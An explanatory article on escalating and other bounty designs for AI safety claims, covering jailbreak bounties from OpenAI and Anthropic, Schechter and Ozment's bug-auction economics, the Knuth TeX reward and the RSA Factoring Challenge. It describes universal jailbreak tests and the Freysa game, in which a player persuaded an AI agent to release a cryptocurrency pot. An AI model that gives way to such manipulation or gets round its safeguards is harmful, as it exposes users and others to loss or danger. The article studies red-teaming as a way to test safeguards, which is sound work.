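# Escalating bounties for AI safety claims that stay unbroken

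## What a bounty on a safety claim is

In July 2026, OpenAI raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a single technique that defeats the biological-risk safeguards of its GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models. In a bounty like this, a developer offers money to anyone who can show that its AI system fails under some kind of attack. In an escalating bounty, the reward grows by a published rule until someone earns it, and the developer can cite the unclaimed sum as a sign of how hard the system is to break.

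OpenAI doubled its reward to $50,000 once and set no rule for later increases, so the reward stays there until OpenAI decides otherwise. If a schedule is fixed in advance, someone looking for a flaw can work out how much the reward would grow if they waited another month, and an observer can tell from the current reward how long the system has gone unbroken. Neither can do this when increases are discretionary. OpenAI gave no reason for the doubling. Perhaps nobody had earned the old reward, or perhaps OpenAI wanted more applicants as it turned a temporary test into an ongoing programme.

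A safety claim is a public statement that an AI system will not do a specified harmful thing under a specified kind of attack. The issuer makes the claim and offers a reward. A searcher, who may be a person, a team or an AI agent, tries to earn the reward by producing a break, which is a demonstration, accepted under the published rules, that the claim is false.

The usual attack on an AI model is a jailbreak, an input that makes the model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) makes this a pass-or-fail test in which one prompt, entered in a fresh chat, must get answers to all five of the company's biosafety questions without triggering its moderation system. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*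 defines a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a vulnerability that consistently gets past the safeguards "across many topics", so somebody has to judge how many topics are enough.

A bounty on a safety claim is modelled on the bug bounty, a software company's offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. The company sets out which systems people may test, a hacker reports a flaw with the steps to reproduce it, and the company pays once its developers have confirmed it. In a 2023 report, the research organisation Rethink Priorities used the name "AI safety bounty" for programmes that apply this procedure to a model's behaviour rather than to the computer systems around the model. AI developers were late to adopt such programmes. In 2024 Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said that many earlier bug bounties had specifically excluded jailbreaks, and that people in the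 field broadly accepted that every deployed model could be jailbroken to some extent, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024).

A company that offers an ordinary bug bounty expects to have bugs and wants to hear about them, but it isn't making a claim. A bounty on a safety claim is also meant to provide assurance, which means that someone other than the issuer has justified confidence that the claim is true.

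### Why outsiders cannot take the developer's word

Economists call a market in which buyers cannot check quality a "market for lemons". In George Akerlof's 1970 example, buyers who cannot tell a sound used car from a bad one, or "lemon", will pay only an average price. Owners of sound cars then keep them off the market, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) applies this idea to software security. Producers cannot credibly claim that their product is secure, so they cannot charge more for security and have little reason to pay for it.

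Ozment reviewed the measures available at the time and found each inadequate. The size or complexity of a program gives a rough idea of how many flaws to expect, but complexity is hard to measure. A company's effort on security does not always produce results. Anyone can count the flaws a company has patched, but the count depends partly on how many people use the product, and relying on it can put companies at a disadvantage for being open about their flaws. In one of Ozment's hypothetical cases, a company pays outsiders to find flaws, fixes the four they report, and then loses customers to a rival that has no known flaws because it never looked for any.

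AI safeguards have the same trouble, as Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique gave access only to routine defensive security work, and every other model the company tried could reproduce the single exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic also said that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. In the same month, a separate researcher claimed to have broken the model. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

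Anthropic may well have been right both times, but a customer without access to its usage records had to take its word or the government's. The industry also has no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak, as Anthropic pointed out. Two honest parties could look at the same output and disagree about whether it was a break.

Stuart Schechter, whose work Ozment was revising, proposed using a price to measure how hard it is to find a flaw in a product. If a company offers a reward for any flaw and nobody claims the reward, then finding a flaw presumably costs more than the reward. The buyer needs to know only the size of the offer and that it still stands, and doesn't need access to the company's records.

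### Five kinds of reward

Issuers and contest organisers have several ways of setting the sum, and an unclaimed reward means something different under each.

- A fixed reward stays at one figure until the issuer announces another. The jailbreak bounties of OpenAI and Anthropic work this way, sometimes with smaller payments for partial success.
- A reward that rises with time starts low and grows by a published rule while no break is reported. After the issuer has paid for a break, the reward returns to its starting value, which is called a reset. Schechter's proposal was of this kind.
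- A reward graded by difficulty puts larger prizes on harder problems from a published list. In the RSA Factoring Challenge, a security company offered prizes for splitting large numbers into their prime factors, and progress up the list gave onlookers a measure of what searchers could do.
- A reward tied to the value at risk is a share of what an attacker could have stolen. It suits crypto protocols, which are programs that hold their users' money, because anyone can look up the sum at stake.
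- A pool fed by failed attempts grows each time somebody pays to try and does not succeed.

Freysa, a game that opened in November 2024, is an example of the pool. Its makers gave an AI agent control of a pot of cryptocurrency and charged players for each message they sent to persuade it to hand the pot over. Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, counted 195 participants and 482 messages before one player succeeded, when a message cost $444.36 and the prize was worth around $45,000. (The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) put the value slightly higher.) At those prices, someone playing for money needed to believe that the next message had about a one-in-a-hundred chance of working. The pool grew with the number of attempts, whereas a rising reward grows with time, even if nobody is trying. However, the fee keeps away people who would have tried without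 being paid, and the makers of a game are not vouching for a product as a developer would be.

Contests also mix these forms. *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship* describes an event in which Gray Swan, a company that runs jailbreaking competitions, invited the public to attack 25 anonymised models. The first person to jailbreak a model earned $1,000 if it was among the first twenty to be broken, and $2,000 if it was among the last five. Pay rose with survival, but by rank and in a single step. The last five models would have carried the doubled bounty even if all 25 had been weak, so reaching the last five showed only that a model was harder to break than the other twenty. Another Gray Swan contest, *Harmful AI Assistant*, set aside $10,000 to pay out automatically on a schedule fixed in advance, which favoured the fastest participants.

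### Paying the attacker or paying the defender

All these arrangements pay whoever breaks the system. A sponsor can also pay whoever built a system that nobody managed to break.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers. Defenders would submit programs that label a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain when unsure. Attackers would get everything, including the source code and the trained model, and could submit any picture they liked. A single confident mistake on an image that all the human judges found unambiguous would break a defence.

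Half the prize pool would go to the first defence to stay unbroken for 90 days after it was "staked", meaning that a prize for breaking it had been posted. The organisers said they might also offer smaller prizes for surviving fewer days. Attackers would share the other half in small sums, one for each defence broken. Before paying a defender, the review board would recheck every failed attack to confirm that the judges had been right to reject it. Of all the designs from AI laboratories, this one comes closest to tying pay to time survived, though the time counts in the defender's favour and the main prize is paid all at once on day 90.

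One clause in the proposal brings it closer to a developer backing its own claim. A team could itself put up the attackers' prize for breaking its defence, and would get the money back, along with its share of the defenders' prize, if nobody succeeded. A team that doubted its defence would have had reason not to put up the money.

A commercial issuer hardly needs a defenders' prize because, in Ozment's account, customers buy more of its product when the reward on it has gone unclaimed. A defenders' prize makes sense when the builders are researchers with nothing to sell and a third party can fund it. Someone must also pay the attackers separately, since a defence that nobody attacks would easily survive 90 days.

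The 2018 design has produced few results. Brown and Olsson (2018) said in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* that the prize contest would open once defenders had conclusively beaten a set of fixed warm-up attacks. Defenders claimed to have done so in an entry from December 2019. The project's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, describes the organisers as checking that entry and preparing to launch the prize contest. It lists warm-up scores but no results from the prize contest.

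### Finding flaws and giving evidence

A bounty can help the issuer find flaws to fix, and it can give outsiders evidence about whether the claim is true. A design that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other.

OpenAI's biological-risk programme leans heavily towards the first. The company selects the applicants and has them sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is sensible when they may discover how to get dangerous biological information out of a model. But an outsider who hears only that the reward is $50,000 does not know how many people searched, for how long, or whether one of them succeeded. Rethink Priorities also pointed out that people who would have explored a model's weaknesses anyway, and published what they found, now have a financial reason to keep quiet.

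Some programmes produce almost no evidence of the second kind because they test no claim. In 2022 OpenAI ran a feedback contest for ChatGPT. A panel gave 20 prizes of $500 in credits to the most useful of about 1,500 entries. Rethink Priorities reported one researcher's view that the entries added examples of known problems without revealing new ones. The entries may have been useful to OpenAI's engineers, but they could not confirm or refute any claim about what ChatGPT would refuse to do.

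Ozment observed that a rising reward saves the issuer money but slows reporting, because a searcher who has already found a flaw may wait for a higher reward, leaving the flaw unfixed in the meantime. An issuer that mainly wants repairs would do better to offer a good price from the first day.

A bounty can help measure security even if it does nothing to improve it. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, argued in 2004 that hunting for flaws in released software might not reduce the total damage from attacks. Ozment replied that even if Rescorla were right, a bounty would still be useful because buyers could use it to compare products. This point has some force for AI, where bounties are less effective at getting flaws fixed. Rethink Priorities expected safety bounties to achieve less than bug bounties because developers find it harder to fix a model quickly than to patch a program.

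### Whether any AI developer runs a rising schedule

No AI developer appears to have published a schedule that automatically raises the reward for breaking a safety claim the longer the claim survives. Up to early December 2026, the public terms of the main programmes set fixed or maximum rewards, which the companies change by announcement.

OpenAI kept its reward for a universal jailbreak at $25,000 for a year before doubling it. It offered that sum for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), for GPT-5 that August (OpenAI, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025), and for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. However, the two 2025 programmes required answers to ten questions and the 2026 programme required answers to five, so even an unchanged reward does not let an outsider compare one year's safeguards with the next.

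Anthropic offered bounties of up to $15,000 in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025, the latter for a different set of safeguards. When it opened a channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks in the summer of 2026, it described a draft severity scale in detail but did not mention an escalating reward.

The largest recent increase came in OpenAI's security bug bounty, which covers flaws in its products and makes no safety claim. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised the top payment in November 2026 to as much as that sum. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) lists bonuses for the quality of a report, for loyalty to the programme and for temporary campaigns. The campaigns pay extra for flaws in new features, so the reward is highest before a feature has had time to show that it is secure. OpenAI also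 topped up its payments to people who had reported a flaw in the previous 30 days, so nobody lost money by reporting just before the increase, whereas under a rising reward an early reporter does lose the later, larger sum.

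## Rewards that rise with time

The idea of a reward that rises over time goes back to Schechter's *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002), a paper on how software companies could compete on security. Strong firewall sales had convinced Schechter that customers would pay for security they understood. But advertising had not helped customers tell secure products from insecure ones, because rivals soon copied any security feature a company advertised. Oracle had promoted its products as "unbreakable", but people kept reporting new flaws in them.

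L. Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram had already suggested putting a price on flaws through tradable credits issued by the government. Schechter thought it would be too hard to set in advance how many credits a flaw in one kind of product should cost compared with a flaw in another. He also thought companies could start a market without the government, because a company can measure the security of a rival's product without asking the rival.

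### Cost to break

Schechter's measure is the cost to break, which he defined as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in a system. He took it from cryptography, where people estimate the least an attacker would have to spend on equipment to break a cipher using the best known techniques. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who is only after money. Schechter noted that this holds only if the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Software rarely meets this condition, because a flaw in one copy of a program is usually in every copy.

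Nobody can calculate the cost of breaking a large program the way cryptographers do for a cipher, so Schechter used two rewards to set lower and upper bounds on that cost.

The company starts with its rival's product and offers a reward for the first report of a flaw that includes a working exploit. If someone accepts $100, a criminal could have bought the same exploit from that person for $100, so breaking the rival's product costs at most $100 and probably less.

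The company offers a reward for each distinct flaw in its own product, repairs each one, and continues until the reports stop. Anyone who expected to find a flaw for less than the reward had a reason to look for it, and to report it rather than sell it to a criminal who offered less. The unclaimed reward is a lower bound on the cost of breaking the product, provided that capable people looked. If it is higher than the upper bound on the cost of breaking the rival's product, the company has shown that its own product is more secure.

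The comparison holds only until the rival repairs the flaw. Schechter therefore wanted a trusted third party to confirm the purchase without revealing the flaw to the rival, and a confidentiality agreement to stop the seller from selling it again. Ozment illustrated the tactic with SecureCompany, the fictional company that lost customers to a rival with no known flaws. SecureCompany pays a third party to offer $100 for a flaw in the rival's product. A report soon arrives, and SecureCompany advertises that it offers $250 for a flaw in its own product, while flaws in the rival's sell for $100. The rival then has to match the $250. In the meantime, the rival's customers are using a program with a flaw that the finder and the third party know about but the rival does not.

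Schechter let the reward rise to save money. A company that does not yet know how hard its product is to break has to guess what fixed reward to offer. If it guesses too high, it overpays for every easy flaw, and there may be many. If the reward starts low and climbs, the company buys the easy flaws cheaply and can use the price of the latest ones to estimate the cost of breaking the product.

Competition between searchers keeps the price down. Suppose Alice can find a flaw for $200 and Bob can find one for $500. Alice would like to wait until the reward is much higher than $200, but once it passes $500 Bob has a reason to start searching, so she has to report before then. The company pays between $200 and $500. The price therefore overstates the cost to break, which is Alice's $200. The error could be large if one searcher is much better than everyone else.

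### The schedule and its budget

Ozment wrote the rule as R = R0 + rt, where R is the current reward, R0 the starting reward, r the rate of growth and t the time since anyone last claimed the reward. The issuer publishes a single figure and pays a fraction of it for less serious problems. In Ozment's example, the issuer pays the whole reward for a flaw that gives a remote attacker full control of a machine, four-fifths for one that lets an existing user gain extra powers, and a tenth for a minor defect in the user interface. Every payment, even for a minor defect, resets t to zero and R to R0, because defects can be related.

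SecureCompany uses this rule before it launches its product. It sets R0 at $100 and has the third party give test copies to searchers. After ten hours, Alice reports a minor defect and earns $11, a tenth of the $110 reward. Two months and several finds later, the reward has gone unclaimed for 14 days and stands at $436. The company decides the product is ready to sell and starts a new schedule at $250 for security flaws only. Searchers find four, and then 32 days pass without a report. The company tells the trade press that a reward of $1,018 remains unclaimed.

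Ozment wrote that the reward grows by $1 a day, but he used $1 an hour in his calculations. After a few weeks, the two rates give very different rewards.

| Event | Payment or reward at $1 an hour, as in Ozment's sums | At $1 a day, as in his text |
|---|---|---|
| Minor defect after ten hours, from $100 | $11 | $10.04 |
| 14 quiet days, from $100 | $436 | $114 |
| 32 quiet days, from $250 | $1,018 | $282 |

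The slip doesn't weaken the argument, but it shows how much the advertised figure depends on a rate the company chose. By Schechter's reasoning, $1,018 is better evidence than $282 because a larger reward for finding a flaw went unclaimed. But the reward passed $1,000 only on the last day, so nobody had much time to search for that amount.

Before launch, the company uses the schedule to decide when to stop testing, releasing the product only after the reward has gone unclaimed for some time. After launch, R0 is the level of security the company promises its customers, and the company may let the reward grow from there or hold it constant. A growing reward is better publicity while no one is reporting flaws, but a fifth flaw would drop SecureCompany's reward from $1,018 back to $250 just as the company was making its product safer by repairing that flaw.

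The cost is fairly easy to forecast because the issuer needs to guess only how many flaws people will report, not when. In slightly different notation, Ozment estimated the budget as rT + vR0, where T is the total time the schedule runs and v is the number of flaws reported. Each payment consists of the starting reward, R0, plus the growth since the previous payment, and the periods of growth cannot add up to more than T. If SecureCompany ran its $250 schedule for a year at $1 an hour and bought four flaws, it would need $8,760 for the growth and $1,000 for the starting rewards, or $9,760 in all. This estimate is on the high side because it assumes the full reward for every flaw and includes growth after the last report, which nobody collects.

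The main difficulty is the number of flaws. Ozment warned that reports often surge after a launch, because customers use a product in conditions the testers did not reproduce. A company that had promised a high starting reward would have to pay it for each report, including to researchers who used to send in their findings for free.

R0 and r are also difficult to choose, as Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* The issuer does not know how much work a flaw will take to find, how many people are searching or how often their finds will overlap. The paper has data on 35 public programmes run through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. Finds usually peaked within weeks of a programme's start and then declined, roughly in proportion to time raised to the power −0.4. At that rate, the tenth week brings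 about 40% as many finds as the first. Later bugs paid more on average, but the chance of finding one fell faster than the pay rose, and researchers moved to newer programmes. The study did not test Schechter's schedule, but its data suggest that a reward may have to grow quickly to keep people searching, and a high r is expensive.

### Waiting or reporting

A searcher who holds back a flaw to wait for a higher reward risks getting nothing, because the issuer pays only the first person to report it and a rival may report it first.

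Ozment did not model this choice formally, but in his example the reward grows by $1 an hour, or $24 a day. At $100, waiting another day is therefore worthwhile if the chance of losing the flaw to a rival in that time is below about 19%. The threshold falls to about 5% at $436 and about 2% at $1,018. Waiting becomes less attractive as the reward grows, because another day always adds $24 but puts a larger sum at risk.

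The searcher also has to consider reports of other flaws. If Bob reports a different flaw from Alice's, she can still sell hers, but the reward has gone back to R0, and she must either accept that or wait for it to rise again. Ozment expected searchers with valuable finds to wait.

Ozment thought that uncertainty about rivals would help the issuer. Tibor Neugebauer and Paul Pezanis-Christou had run laboratory auctions in which bidders were unsure how many items would come up for sale. The bidders who valued the items most held back at first and bid more aggressively later, while those who valued them least began aggressively. Ozment applied the result to a market with one buyer and concluded that the issuer would pay less on average if searchers did not know how long they could still sell their flaws.

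Uncertainty about how long the whole programme will last has the opposite effect. Searchers have to learn how a product works before they can find flaws in it, and they will be more willing to do so if they expect many rewards. Ozment therefore wanted the issuer to promise to run the programme until it had paid out a minimum sum or lasted a minimum time, whichever came first. He also suggested a high starting reward for the first flaw or two, to attract searchers.

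### A Dutch auction in reverse

Schechter described his scheme as a market. Ozment argued that it was an auction, because only the company that makes a product can repair it, and that company soon becomes the only important buyer of the product's flaws. He called his improved version a bug auction.

Ozment called the bug auction a reverse Dutch auction because one buyer starts with a very low price and raises it until a seller accepts. In an ordinary Dutch auction, the seller starts with a very high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts. Both are first-price auctions, since the sale takes place at the price that was accepted. In an English auction, buyers outbid each other until only one is left, and the winner pays just over the amount at which the last rival dropped out.

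According to a well-known result in auction theory, the main auction formats bring in the same revenue on average if four conditions hold. Ozment checked whether each condition held for the bug auction.

- Bidders are neutral towards risk. Ozment accepted this because he knew of no evidence against it.
- Each bidder's valuation is private and independent of the others'. He accepted this too, unless searchers collude, because a searcher's valuation depends partly on the work that he or she put in.
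- Bidders are symmetric, meaning that their valuations come from the same probability distribution. This fails, because searchers live in different countries and a given sum is worth more to some than to others. A user who stumbles on a flaw by accident may have no costs at all.
- The auctioneer's revenue comes only from the bids, and not from entry fees. This holds, since searchers spend time and money on their search but do not pay it to the issuer.

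Because symmetry fails, the searcher who would accept the least may not be the one who sells, and the issuer may pay more than it needs to. Ozment saw no remedy, because the issuer would have to tell different kinds of searcher apart, which is hardly possible when anyone can take part anonymously.

The independence condition also looks doubtful. The bug auction depends on some flaws being easier than others for searchers in general to find. But if a flaw is easy for everyone, then everyone's cost of finding it is low, and their valuations are related. The conditions that make searchers fear rivals therefore also make their valuations less independent.

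The formats are not equivalent, and Ozment preferred the reverse Dutch auction mainly because it always offers a reward. A sealed auction has to take place at intervals, or bidders will guess that they have few competitors and ask for more. An English auction needs a pause after each bid so that others can respond. During either delay, a searcher could sell the flaw to criminals first and to the issuer afterwards. The reverse Dutch format also reveals nothing about the number of searchers, which makes collusion harder. A risk-averse issuer would prefer a first-price auction to a second-price one, but this favours Ozment's choice only in part, because such an issuer would like a sealed first-price auction best.

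### How often searchers find the same flaw

A rising reward relies on searchers fearing that someone else will find the same flaw first. Ozment assumed that searchers find flaws in roughly the same order, starting with the easiest. He conceded that without such an order, they would have no rivals to fear and a rising reward might not be useful.

The concession may go slightly too far. Even if no two people found the same flaw, reports of other flaws would reset the reward, so waiting would carry some risk. But nobody else would report the searcher's flaw first, so the searcher could wait through repeated resets until the reward was high enough.

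Rescorla made this challenge in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He assumed that every flaw still in a program is equally likely to be found next, since different researchers examine different parts of the program. The chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw is then no higher than the share of all flaws found during the program's life. If people find 50 of a program's 1,000 flaws, the chance is at most 5%. Rescorla thought the assumption was approximately correct and needed it for his analysis. He noted that if people always found flaws in the same order, another researcher would soon find any flaw that its first finder kept quiet about.

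Rescorla's evidence was about the rate of discovery, and he could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for years, as they would if the supply were practically endless. In a mailing-list exchange under the same title, Rescorla (2004) called the extent of rediscovery an open question that needed more study. He was answering a critic, Thor Lancelot Simon, who said that in his long experience other people were likely to find the same bugs he did.

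A year later, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment counted how often people had independently found the same flaw in Microsoft's products. Microsoft sometimes credits more than one person in its security bulletins for reporting a flaw, so Ozment used the reporters' own announcements and emails to separate people who had worked together from people who had not. Of the 182 flaws in the 2002 to 2004 bulletins for which Microsoft credited anybody, 14 (7.7%) were found independently by two or three people. The share was similar in each of the three years.

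The true figure is probably higher. A second report could count only if it arrived before Microsoft released its patch, which usually took less than three months, and Microsoft may not have credited every repeat. The figure also leaves out criminals who found a flaw and kept it to themselves. However, Microsoft may sometimes have treated two similar flaws as one, which would make the figure too high.

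Ozment suggested several reasons why people find the same flaws. They use similar tools, and the part of a product that matters for security may be small. When someone discovers a new type of flaw, others look for examples of it in popular products, and a new type of target can prompt similar searches. For example, between August and October 2004, people published 22 flaws in software libraries that process images.

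He also questioned whether the supply of flaws is endless. People had found 39 flaws in one version of the OpenBSD operating system over 30 months. Of the statistical models that fitted the data, one implied that only about 4 flaws were left and another implied about 11. A later analysis with more data found that the supply was running down more slowly than these models implied, although reports were still becoming less frequent.

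Ozment set out to reject the idea that rediscovery is too rare to matter, and these results are enough to do that. They support the bug auction much less strongly. If the 7.7% built up over about 90 days, someone holding a flaw would have a chance of just under 0.1% each day of losing it to another finder. On SecureCompany's $100 schedule, a searcher who faced only that risk and cared only about money would do best to wait about three years. The wait is about the same whether the reward grows by $1 an hour or $1 a day, because a faster rate raises both the gain from waiting and the sum at risk.

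Actual waits would be shorter, since other reports would keep resetting the reward and a searcher cannot be sure the product will still be on sale in three years. A well-advertised reward might also draw more people to the same product and make rediscovery more common. Still, the issuer could not count on searchers to report within weeks for fear of rivals. Microsoft's software from 2002 to 2004 is also a poor guide to how often two people would find the same jailbreak.

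### Designs in which the reward falls

Some later writers have recommended the reverse of Schechter's schedule, with a reward that falls as a product becomes more secure or as time passes.

Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, modelled a software vendor that decides how long to test its product before release and how much to pay for a severe flaw afterwards. Ethical and malicious hackers then race to be the first to find one. The vendor's best bounty p has the form

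p = A − B/K

where K is the probability that a severe flaw is still in the product at release. A is larger when the vendor would lose more from an attack or a criminal would gain more, and smaller when ethical hackers also earn a valuable reputation from a find. B depends on the number of hackers of each kind and on how costly it is for the ethical ones to search. Testing for longer reduces K, which makes B/K larger and the best bounty smaller.

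The reason is that hackers put in less effort when a flaw is less likely to exist. An extra dollar of bounty then buys little extra searching, but the vendor must still pay it to people who would have found the flaw anyway.

The model compares products that a vendor releases earlier or later. Each product's bounty stays fixed after launch, so it does not fall over time the way Schechter's rises. The vendor's customers in the model do not treat the bounty as evidence of security, so the vendor gains nothing from a large unclaimed reward, whereas SecureCompany's sales depend on one. A company that only wanted to prevent attacks would have reason to lower its bounty as it became more confident in its product, while one that wanted to convince outsiders would have reason to raise it.

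*CrudiTEE* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a cryptocurrency wallet with a bounty that falls over time. The wallet's operator splits the secret key that authorises payments into several shares, keeps each share in a protected part of a different computer, and replaces all the shares at regular intervals. An attacker who has stolen one share can claim the bounty by handing it in, and this warns the operator before anyone has enough shares to take the money.

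Earlier work on bounties had assumed that a finder would report quickly for fear of competition. Zhou and colleagues replied that an attacker with a previously unknown technique may be the only person who has it, the situation in which Ozment thought a rising reward might be useless. The bounty Zhou and colleagues designed therefore pays for speed directly. It equals the market value of the stolen shares plus a bonus that shrinks steadily to zero by the time the operator replaces the key.

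In their main test, the key is worth 6 units of money and has three shares, so each share is worth 2. The bounty for one share starts at 4.8, the most the operator has budgeted for, and falls to 2 by the end of the period. They calculated how a profit-seeking attacker would respond and scored the bounty on how often the attacker would sell the shares to someone else, how long the attacker would hold them, and how much the operator would pay. Against most of the attackers they considered, this bounty did better than having no bounty or one that rose in line with the value of the shares.

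A falling reward suits the wallet because the operator replaces the key each period, which makes stolen shares worthless. A flaw in ordinary software lasts until someone repairs it. An issuer that lowered its reward over time would discourage people from hoarding such flaws, but it would offer the least money when it wanted to advertise that nobody had succeeded.

### Donald Knuth's reward for errors in TeX

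The computer scientist Donald Knuth offered a rising reward to anyone who found an error in TeX, his program for typesetting books and papers. The website TrueTeX quotes the preface to his book on the program's code, in which Knuth wrote that he believed the final bug had been discovered and removed on 27 November 1985. He promised $20.48 to the first person to find another. This was twice the previous reward, and he planned to double it again in a year because, he wrote, "I really am confident!"

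The doubling began at one cent according to TrueTeX, and at $2.56 according to other accounts. It stopped at $327.68, four doublings after the $20.48. Knuth did not reset the reward after paying it, and in 2021 five errors earned $327.68 each.

On SecureCompany's schedule, waiting becomes less attractive as the reward climbs. But when a reward doubles every year, waiting another year is worthwhile at any reward level if the chance of losing the flaw in that year is less than one in two. At the rediscovery rate in the Microsoft bulletins, the chance would be far below that. The limit of $327.68 solved the problem, since a searcher has no reason to hold on to an error once the reward has stopped growing. Schechter's design also allowed for a maximum, although Ozment thought announcing one would discourage people from taking part.

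Knuth pays a fixed $2.56 for each error found in his books. He calls this one hexadecimal dollar because 256 is written as 100 in base 16. *I Got a Knuth Check for 0x$3.00* (Drozd, 2019) describes receiving three hexadecimal dollars, or $7.68, for finding three errors in *The Art of Computer Programming*. The payment came as a certificate from the imaginary Bank of San Serriffe, which Knuth has sent instead of real cheques since 2008 because of fraud. He will still pay real money to anyone who wants it.

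The five errors that earned the full reward in 2021 came to light more than 35 years after Knuth thought he had fixed the final bug in TeX. They were serious, although they seldom affected anyone. The reward did not measure the cost of breaking TeX, because $327.68 would pay for only a few hours of an expert's time, and people who are happy with a certificate from an imaginary bank are not searching for the money. But the doubling showed that Knuth trusted his program enough to promise more money each year for finding an error.

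## Rewards graded by difficulty: the RSA Factoring Challenge

The RSA Factoring Challenge, which RSA Security ran from 1991 to 2007, offered larger rewards for factoring larger numbers, whereas Knuth's reward grew over time.

### Factoring and encryption

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented the RSA encryption method in 1977. A user chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message to that user, but decrypting it takes a private key, which is easy to work out from the two primes. The method is therefore secure only if nobody can recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that recovering them is hard, and according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), the security of RSA rests on a belief that such numbers are difficult to factor.

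Checking a factorization is much easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm in a few seconds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but finding the primes 89 and 97 from 8,633 takes much longer. If each prime has more than a hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but finding them from their product can take thousands of machines months.

A claimed factorisation therefore needs no judge. Weis (2026) announced a success in *RSA-896* by printing the number and its two factors, which anyone can multiply together to check the result. RSA Security did not need to know the answers either. It generated the numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive, so nobody could steal or leak the answers.

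### The prizes and who won them

The first reward came before the company's challenge, in 1977, when the three inventors published a message encrypted with a 129-digit number and offered $100 to anyone who could read it. Many people thought this would take millions of years, according to MathWorld's *RSA Number*. In April 1994, more than 600 volunteers sharing the work over the internet recovered the text, "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage."

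RSA Laboratories, the company's research arm, opened the challenge in March 1991 with numbers of 100 to 500 digits, spaced ten digits apart. A complicated formula set the prizes. The company wanted to encourage research on factoring and help its customers choose key lengths. The 100-digit number was factored after about two weeks.

In 2001 the company replaced the numbers on its prize list with eight new ones, each with a fixed prize. The older numbers are named for their length in decimal digits, and the newer ones for their length in binary digits, or bits. Cook points out in *New RSA number factored* that RSA-768 is therefore smaller than RSA-260.

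| Number | Decimal digits | Prize from 2001 | Date factored | Prize paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-576 | 174 | $10,000 | December 2003 | Yes |
| RSA-640 | 193 | $20,000 | November 2005 | Yes |
| RSA-704 | 212 | $30,000 | July 2012 | No, too late |
| RSA-768 | 232 | $50,000 | December 2009 | No, too late |
| RSA-896 | 270 | $75,000 | September 2026 | No, too late |
| RSA-1024 | 309 | $100,000 | Not yet | No |
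| RSA-1536 | 463 | $150,000 | Not yet | No |
| RSA-2048 | 617 | $200,000 | Not yet | No |

The company paid out $30,000 of the $635,000 on this list, in two prizes to a group led by the German mathematician Jens Franke. It closed the challenge in 2007. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* quotes the company's explanation that the industry now understood the strength of common algorithms much better and no longer needed the challenges. Two and a half years later, a team factored RSA-768, which would have earned $50,000 if the challenge had still been open.

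People have kept working through the list without prizes. The largest RSA number factored by 1 December 2026 was RSA-896, according to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks the records. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored it on 19 September 2026 with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. In November Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-270, which has 270 decimal digits, like RSA-896, but is one bit shorter.

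### What the list measured

The prizes rose with the size of the number, not with time, so each success showed how far attackers had got. The largest RSA number factored had 129 digits in 1994, 155 in 1999, 200 in 2005, 232 in 2009, 250 in 2020 and 270 in 2026. A bank that used RSA could compare this record with the length of its own keys and switch to longer ones in time. Nobody who used a long key lost anything when Franke's group factored RSA-576.

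With a graded list, an observer can see attackers solve the easier problems before they reach the harder ones. A rising reward on a single system gives no such warning before the system is broken, and by then people are already relying on it.

The observer can also estimate how far attackers still are from factoring the keys in use today, most of which have at least 2,048 bits. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring RSA-1024 takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, which is within reach of a very large computing company, and that factoring RSA-2048 takes about 35 billion times as much. These figures assume that attackers keep using the best algorithm now known, the general number field sieve, and ignore practical limits such as memory.

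The numbers that nobody had factored were much less informative. RSA-704 remained unfactored for two and a half years after RSA-768 was factored, although it is smaller and easier. RSA-260 remained unfactored for more than six years after a team factored RSA-250 in February 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of that team, expected RSA-260 to take only about three times as much computing and called it "certainly feasible", according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* For six years nobody cared enough to pay for the computing, so the lack of a factorization did not show that RSA-260 was out of reach.

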